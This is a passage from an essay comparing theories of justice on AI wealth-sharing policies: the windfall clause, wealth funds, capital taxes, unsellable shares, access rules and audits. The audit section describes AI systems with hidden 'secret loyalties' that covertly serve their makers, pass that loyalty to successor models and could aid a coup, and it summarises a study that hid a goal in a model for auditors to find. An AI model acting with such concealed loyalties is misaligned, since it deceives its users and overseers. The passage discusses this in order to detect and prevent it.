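A leading state could instead share what AI produces. Someone who judges harm in absolute material terms has reason to favour this, because cheap medicines, cheap energy and extra income would make people in other countries better off even if their governments fell further behind. Grieco's realists would ask whether the recipients could also use the benefits to build military power. Vaccines would add little to a rival's strength, but chips or the most capable models would add a great deal. A government worried about relative gains could therefore still share a lot, particularly with countries that pose no threat to it.

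However, states that receive these benefits depend on whoever provides them. A country that relied on American or Chinese AI to run its hospitals and power grid might be far richer but unable to refuse its supplier's demands. Even if the supplier never made any demands, republicans would object to the dependence. A whole country could lose access to a foreign AI system much as Kuwaitis can lose their benefits when their state stops recognising them as citizens.

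Republicans and relational egalitarians therefore have more reason to favour shared control, such as an international body that could license the largest AI projects and inspect their computers. In 1946 the United States proposed a similar arrangement for nuclear technology, the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have owned or managed all potentially dangerous nuclear activities. The United States would have given up its bombs only after controls were in place, while the Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned first. The plan failed because neither would accept a period in which the other had the advantage.

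An AI agreement would face the same problem, although data centres the size of Colossus 2 are visible from space. It would also matter which states took part. The joint US–Chinese control imagined in *AI 2040* would reduce each government's fear of the other, but every other state would face two powers that had agreed to act together. To have any security, those states would need a say in the arrangement or some means of resisting it.

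## Which policies each view supports

When judging policies for sharing the gains from AI, sufficientarians care most about raising the minimum that everyone has, egalitarians about narrowing the gap between the richest and everyone else, and republicans about adding checks on the powerful. Longtermists care most about letting many people's values shape the long-run future and about reducing the risk of catastrophe. Few policies do all of this, so people who agree on the facts can still disagree about what a government should do.

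### How much control each scheme gives

Trammell and Ho rank schemes for sharing AI wealth by how much control they give ordinary people over the capital that produces it. Philanthropy gives the least, because the owners decide whether to pay anything. Universal basic income gives a little more, since recipients can still vote for politicians who tax and regulate companies. A sovereign wealth fund adds shareholder rights, which the state exercises, and it keeps receiving dividends if a company moves abroad. Universal basic capital gives those rights to individuals, who can vote their own shares. Universal basic capital would give the most control if it came with switches that let each owner direct, shut down or even destroy particular machines. Trammell and Ho include these switches to show how far control could go, but admit that they might sound cartoonish and could be immensely dangerous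 in critical infrastructure.

Suppose a company has one owner, nine other people own nothing, and its profit is 100. A 20 per cent tax on the profit, shared equally among all ten people, leaves the owner with 82 and gives each of the others 2. Transferring 20 per cent of the shares to all ten equally divides the profit in the same way, but it also gives each of the other nine 2 per cent of the votes. The owner still has 82 per cent of the votes and can outvote the rest combined. To outvote the owner, the nine would need a transfer of about 56 per cent of the shares, and they would all have to vote the same way. If a public fund received the shares instead, just over half would be enough, but whoever ran the fund would cast the votes.

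A company can also separate votes from profits. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 60 per cent of the votes at Meta with roughly 13 per cent of its shares, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. A government could therefore give the public most of a company's profits and almost no control over it. It could also end the extra votes, which would reduce a founder's control without taking any of their shares. Someone who objects to unequal power but not to unequal wealth has reason to try abolishing the extra votes before a wealth tax.

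Neither the tax nor the shares guarantees a floor. If the company's profit falls to 40, both pay each person only 0.8, and keeping everyone at 2 would require a 50 per cent tax that year. A sufficientarian therefore has reason to want a payment fixed by law, even if shares would pay more on average. A republican might accept a less steady income from shares in return for votes.

People could also use a basic income to buy shares, so Trammell and Ho ask why the state should hand out capital instead of cash. One possible reason is that people may save too little because they are used to relying on wages and the state. Another is that a large fund may invest more cheaply than millions of individuals can. The reason that matters most to republicans and egalitarians is that widely spread ownership may protect everyone, including people who own nothing, from the very rich. Individual buyers have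 little incentive to pay for that protection. In the company of ten, one person's 2 per cent never changes the result of a vote, so a sensible buyer would choose cheaper non-voting shares, even if all nine would be safer with everyone holding voting shares.

### The windfall clause

The windfall clause is the most detailed proposal near the philanthropic end. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies promise to donate part of any enormous future profits, and that they make this promise before any of them is close to earning that much. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent of profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent of those between 1 and 10 per cent, and half of anything more.

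In their example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes 1 per cent of $2.4 trillion and 20 per cent of $2.3 trillion, or about $488 billion, which is just under a tenth of its profit. Shared among ten billion people, this would be about $49 each. If it went only to people in extreme poverty, and their number were the same as today, each would receive about $600.

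The promise looked cheap because the windfall seemed unlikely and distant. O'Keefe and colleagues assumed a 1 per cent chance of it and discounted future costs by 10 per cent a year, which put the expected cost at $649 million, about 60 per cent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. They argue that the low expected cost also makes the clause legal, because American courts judge directors' decisions by what they could expect at the time. But if the chance were 10 per cent, the expected cost would be about $6.5 billion, and higher still if the profits came sooner. Companies are therefore likely to become less willing to sign as they get closer to a windfall.

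O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, but the clause needs only a company's consent, not a political majority, and it can send money across borders. *Democratising AI* (2023) also treats the clause as a middle way, partly because taxes might not capture enough of a monopoly's profits. For a republican, a legally enforceable contract is better than a gift, but the company would still keep nine-tenths of its profit and all its votes.

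No leading AI company appears to have signed the clause. OpenAI adopted something similar in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and assigned anything above that to its non-profit parent. It dropped the cap in 2025 and gave the non-profit an ordinary equity stake of about a quarter of the company. O'Keefe and colleagues had worried that signatories would exploit loopholes or hide their profits. OpenAI's case suggests a company may instead change its commitment before it owes anything.

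### Taxing and capping large fortunes

A tax doesn't depend on owners' consent. Trammell and Patel prefer taxing capital to taxing only the income from it, because spreading ownership also spreads power. They say that if only income mattered, it would be more efficient for the state to own all the capital and share out the proceeds. A sufficientarian concerned only with material needs could accept that arrangement, but a republican could not, because it would put the whole economy under one authority.

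The main difficulty is that capital can move. Suppose an investor has 100 units in each of two countries, one country raises its tax, and the investor puts all new returns into the other. If capital earns 5 per cent a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much capital as the high-tax country after about eight years. If it earns 100 per cent, this will take less than a year. Robot factories wouldn't need skilled local workers, and some might operate at sea or in space, beyond any country's jurisdiction. Trammell and Patel therefore think the tax would have to be global. They expect agreement to be difficult, partly because a country that attracted most of the capital could outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

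They also consider narrower measures. Landowners can't move land abroad to avoid a tax, but land and other natural resources account for only about 5 per cent of income, so taxing them would not contain inequality. A tax on large inheritances would probably discourage saving less than other taxes on capital, because about half of what people leave is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. The state could also top up small inheritances and give every child a starting sum. It could require rich people to spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, as American foundations must, but the foundations' minimum of 5 per cent would be far too low. A fortune that earned 30 per cent could meet it and still grow by more than a fifth a year. Such a rule might also encourage political spending unless the law excluded that spending from the minimum.

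The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns argues for an upper limit on wealth because she thinks it is morally wrong to be too rich, a view called limitarianism. She calls money beyond what a person needs to flourish fully "surplus money". Axelsen and Nielsen argue that owners lose nothing of moral weight when this money is redistributed, even if they mind losing it. They imagine pupils from a rich country who visit a poor one and burn some of the local currency for fun. The poverty and the pupils' unearned advantage are already unjust, they argue, but the injustice is worse when some people have so much that they can waste it. Axelsen and Nielsen accept that if most large fortunes fund useful production, that is a reason against redistribution, but they think the poor would still have a complaint.

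AI would quickly make a fixed cap on wealth out of date. After 100-fold growth, anyone with $50,000 in shares today would have $5 million, roughly the level at which Axelsen and Nielsen say extreme wealth clearly begins. Robeyns avoids this problem by measuring what money lets its owner do instead of naming a sum. A cap also needs a rule about where the excess goes. If founders have to sell shares to stay below the cap and a few investment firms buy them, personal fortunes will shrink, but control of AI may remain concentrated.

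### Shares that nobody can sell

Spreading ownership achieves little if people soon sell what they receive. Between 1992 and 1994, Russia gave almost every citizen a voucher that could buy shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers cheaply because they needed cash during very high inflation or didn't know what the vouchers were worth. Managers and outside investors bought them, and within a few years a small group controlled much of Russian industry.

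Some critics of tradable claims on AI wealth conclude that people should not be able to sell such claims, borrow against them or lease them out for very long periods. Most countries already forbid people to sell their organs, and Americans can't sell their future Social Security payments. Even a low rate of selling matters over time. If 3 per cent of small shareholders sold each year and none bought back in, only 22 per cent would still have shares after 50 years.

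Russia's experience supports this conclusion only in part. Some of the largest Russian fortunes came from the "loans for shares" auctions of 1995, in which well-connected bankers acquired stakes in oil and metals companies directly from the state at low prices. A ban on selling vouchers would not have prevented that, nor would it have helped millions of scattered shareholders control their companies' managers.

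Congress tried shares that people cannot sell when it settled Alaska Natives' land claims in 1971. As part of the settlement, it gave them shares in new regional and village corporations and barred sales for 20 years. It later extended the ban unless a corporation's shareholders voted to lift it. The corporations have remained largely Native-owned. Some have paid good dividends, and others have struggled. The 1971 law gave shares only to people alive at the time. Those born later had to inherit shares or wait for their corporation to issue more, so a permanent scheme would need a rule for newcomers.

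A ban on sales also has drawbacks for shareholders. Someone who needs an operation can't sell shares to pay for it, and someone close to retirement can't exchange them for a safer investment. A sufficientarian might therefore prefer a guaranteed income together with shares that people can sell. Egalitarians and republicans have more reason to accept these drawbacks, because each sale gives the buyer more power over everyone else.

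### Public funds and dividends

American politicians and AI companies put forward many such schemes in 2025 and 2026. In 2025 Congress created investment accounts for children and promised $1,000 for each American child born between 2025 and 2028. At a 7 per cent return, that would grow to about $3,400 by the age of 18, so the accounts are a very small version of universal basic capital. Prospect's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* reports that Donald Trump ordered plans for a national wealth fund in 2025. In June 2026 he said AI companies would give something back and the public would "become very rich". Economists have warned that the government would have to borrow to build up a fund because it runs a deficit.

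Several AI leaders favour cash payments. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) reports that Elon Musk has called for a federal "universal HIGH INCOME". It also quotes Dario Amodei warning billionaires that if they don't support a good version of higher taxes, they will get "a bad version designed by a mob". Acemoglu and Robinson argue that fear of unrest also led earlier elites to share their wealth. That fear may fade if AI makes revolt hopeless.

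In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund, partly financed by AI companies. The fund would invest in those companies and in businesses that adopt AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens (The Next Web, 2026). OpenAI also suggested taxing automated labour and relying less on payroll taxes. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the proposals as early and exploratory. OpenAI warned that the gains could concentrate in "a small number of firms like OpenAI" (quoted in The Decoder). A fund with small stakes in many companies would provide a steadier income than one with only AI shares, but it would have less influence over AI.

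Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* links the policy response to the unemployment rate. At about 5 per cent, Anthropic would open existing capital accounts to more people and let them hold stakes in AI companies. At 10 per cent, it would prioritise expanding unemployment insurance. If unemployment reached unprecedented levels, it would consider basic income, sovereign wealth funds and ways of sharing equity. In an essay of the same name, Amodei suggests funding a basic income by taxing the relevant companies or raising capital gains tax. Anthropic's plan mainly addresses hardship, which is an absolute harm. If most people kept their jobs while the owners of AI became thousands of times richer, unemployment wouldn't trigger the larger measures, though Anthropic says governments should also watch wages and labour's share of income.

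Senator Bernie Sanders proposed the largest transfer in June 2026. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* says the biggest AI companies would hand over half their stock in a one-time tax. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI* says the bill would apply to leading AI companies with annual revenue of at least $200 million. The fund would be worth about $7 trillion and pay out 5 per cent a year, or just over $1,000 a person. The dividend in *AI 2040* starts at $25,000 a year, and the fund would have to grow about 25-fold to pay that much.

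A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and could block decisions it considered harmful to the public. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. A republican would worry most about the commission's power, which Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* highlights. If the commission decided by majority, four people could control half the votes in every leading AI company. The bill would strongly check the present owners, but the commission would need checking too. Scott Stanford, in *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies' Riches*, objects that all these plans leave the equity with the government. Giving the shares to individuals would avoid that, but scattered shareholders would find it harder to stop a dangerous project.

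A fund also gives the public a financial interest in the companies the public is supposed to restrain, as The New Republic points out. The better the fund works as a floor, the more voters would lose by slowing AI down. If a safety rule cut AI profits and dividends by a tenth, each person would lose about $100 a year from a dividend of $1,000, but $2,500 from one of $25,000.

### Access to AI

People who own no part of AI can still benefit from using it, especially if it becomes much cheaper. If its price fell by 90% each year, work that costs $100,000 today would cost $100 in three years. Sufficientarians would have good reason to welcome this, because advice and services that only rich people can now afford could become available to nearly everyone.

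Falling prices would do less to narrow the gap. If prices fell to a tenth of their current level in a year, a person with $1,000 and a company with $1 million could each buy ten times as much, but the company could still buy 1,000 times as much as the person. Lower prices also wouldn't give anyone else access to the models that companies use but never release.

Security is the best reason for withholding a model. Amodei says that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed that advanced AI could help people disrupt the financial system and critical infrastructure through cyberattacks, and that biological risks may soon follow. If one person in a million would use a model to start an epidemic, releasing it to a billion people would reach 1,000 of them, and safeguards that stopped 99 per cent would still leave 10. This danger matters on all four views, but companies can also use it as an excuse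 to keep an advantage.

80,000 Hours suggests sharing the best systems widely when this is safe, and otherwise sharing them with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors. Sharing them only with trusted bodies would do little for most people's own abilities, but it would prevent a company from being the only one to understand what its systems can do. Building data centres in several democracies would also spread the ability to run the systems.

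Amodei proposes that anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them. This relative standard makes sense because a lawyer's value in court depends on how good the opposing lawyer is. However, access to the same model would not put the two sides on equal terms if the government could run 10,000 copies and the defendant could afford only one.

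Businesses that build on another company's model also depend on its owner. *AI Neutrality* (2026) discusses this problem, drawing on disputes over net neutrality and on Anthropic's action in January 2026 against outside tools that used Claude without authorisation. A rule requiring suppliers to serve customers on equal terms would limit their ability to cut off a rival at will, and republicans would value that limit even if it made nobody richer. Suppliers would still need to be able to exclude dangerous users.

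### Audits, divided authority and regulation

An AI system has a secret loyalty if it appears to work for its users but covertly serves someone else. 80,000 Hours warns that such a system could pass its loyalty on to the models it helps build, and that governments and armies could eventually be using those models. Wide share ownership would offer little protection against a coup by such systems.

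Audits can sometimes find a model's hidden aims. For "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed. This suggests that auditors need access to a company's models and training data, which is a problem if the people under investigation control that access. A law could give outside auditors a right to it. Real conspirators might still hide a model's loyalty better than the researchers hid their goal.

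A system that is openly loyal to one person is dangerous too. Amodei wants courts and legislatures, as well as commanders, to oversee autonomous weapons, perhaps with judges or a legal panel holding an "off switch". He also wants governments to ban the domestic use of these weapons. Companies and armies could require several people to approve major instructions. If a would-be dictator has a 20 per cent chance of winning over any one official, requiring approval from three out of five cuts the chance of success to about 6 per cent, but only if the officials decide independently. If one leader appoints all five, the rule may add very little protection.

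Checks on one group can strengthen another. 80,000 Hours notes that government oversight may make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. Amodei thinks neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of powerful AI.

Laws that regulate AI companies have to deal with the same problem. Amodei says that Anthropic helped to pass transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, but that disclosure is no longer enough. Anthropic now proposes federal rules modelled on those for aircraft:

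- Qualified outside testers would have to examine every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.
- The government could block or deter the release of a model if the tests showed unacceptable risks.
- Companies would have to protect their models against theft and promptly report serious safety incidents.

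These rules would add checks on companies but do almost nothing directly for the floor or the gap in wealth. A republican would also ask who checks the regulator, since a president who controlled it could block a critic's model and approve an ally's. Anthropic would therefore let the regulator block models only for four risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three) and add protections against political favouritism. A model secretly loyal to its maker might pass tests for all four risks, so a law meant to prevent a coup would also need to require an audit for hidden loyalties.

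### Where the rankings reverse

The table shows how the main policies perform on the four questions.

| Policy | Raises the floor | Narrows the gap | Adds checks on the powerful | Keeps many values in play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | Yes, if companies honour it | Slightly | No | Slightly |
| Basic income funded by taxes on AI | Yes | Somewhat | Little | Little |
| Public wealth fund | Yes, though payments vary | Somewhat | Depends on who votes the shares | Depends on who votes the shares |
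| Shares that people can sell | Until they sell | Until they sell | A little, until they sell | Until they sell |
| Shares that people cannot sell | Yes, though dividends vary | Yes | Somewhat | Yes |
| Progressive capital tax | If the state pays out the revenue | Yes | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Wealth cap | If the excess goes to people with less | Yes | Depends on who gets the excess | Depends on who gets the excess |
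| Wide access to AI | Yes | Little | Somewhat | Yes, but with more risk of misuse |
| Audits and divided authority | No, but they help protect it | Not in wealth | Yes | Yes |
| Cutting only the leader's resources | No | Yes | Often | Depends on the leader's values |

The last column is the most speculative. In Forethought's model, the benefit of adding powerholders levels off at around a million, so extending shares from a million Americans to every American would add little. A longtermist who accepts the model should therefore prioritize audits and divided authority over universal shares, while an egalitarian might do the opposite.

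The views differ most clearly on levelling down. Suppose the weaker group has 100 units and the stronger has 30,000, and a government can pass only one of two laws. A ban on the largest data centres would leave the weaker group at 100 units and cut the stronger group to 300. A light tax would raise the weaker group to 130 units and leave the stronger with 29,970.

A sufficientarian who sets the threshold at 120 units should choose the tax, while one who sets it at 10 has no justice-based reason to prefer either law. An egalitarian who cares about power should choose the ban, because in a contest where each side's chance of winning equals its share of the spending, the ban raises the weaker group's chance from 0.3 to 25 per cent, and the tax raises it only to 0.4 per cent. A republican would want to know whether the stronger group could still interfere with impunity after the ban, and whether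 the officials enforcing the ban could too. A longtermist would probably favour the ban if it prevented a takeover, but not if the stronger group was paying for pandemic defences that nobody else would fund.

Much of this disagreement depends on counting only material goods. A sufficientarian who thinks people also need enough political influence would say a 0.4 per cent chance is too little, and could join the egalitarian in choosing the ban. The two might disagree again once the stronger group was down to 300 units, because the egalitarian would want to narrow the gap further, while the sufficientarian might think a one-in-four chance is enough.

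All four views support audits of AI systems for hidden loyalties and rules that prevent any one person from commanding armed AI systems, because these measures make a coup less likely. A coup could remove the floor on living standards, make power far more unequal, eliminate every check on power, and put a handful of people in charge of the future. The measures cost little compared with what AI could produce, so even someone who cares only about material living standards would give up little for them.

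The four views also give reasons to make a basic payment a legal right. For sufficientarians, the payment is itself the minimum everyone should have, and for egalitarians and republicans, it makes people less dependent on the rich. Longtermists have a weaker reason, which is that people with some property have something to bargain with when others divide up the future.
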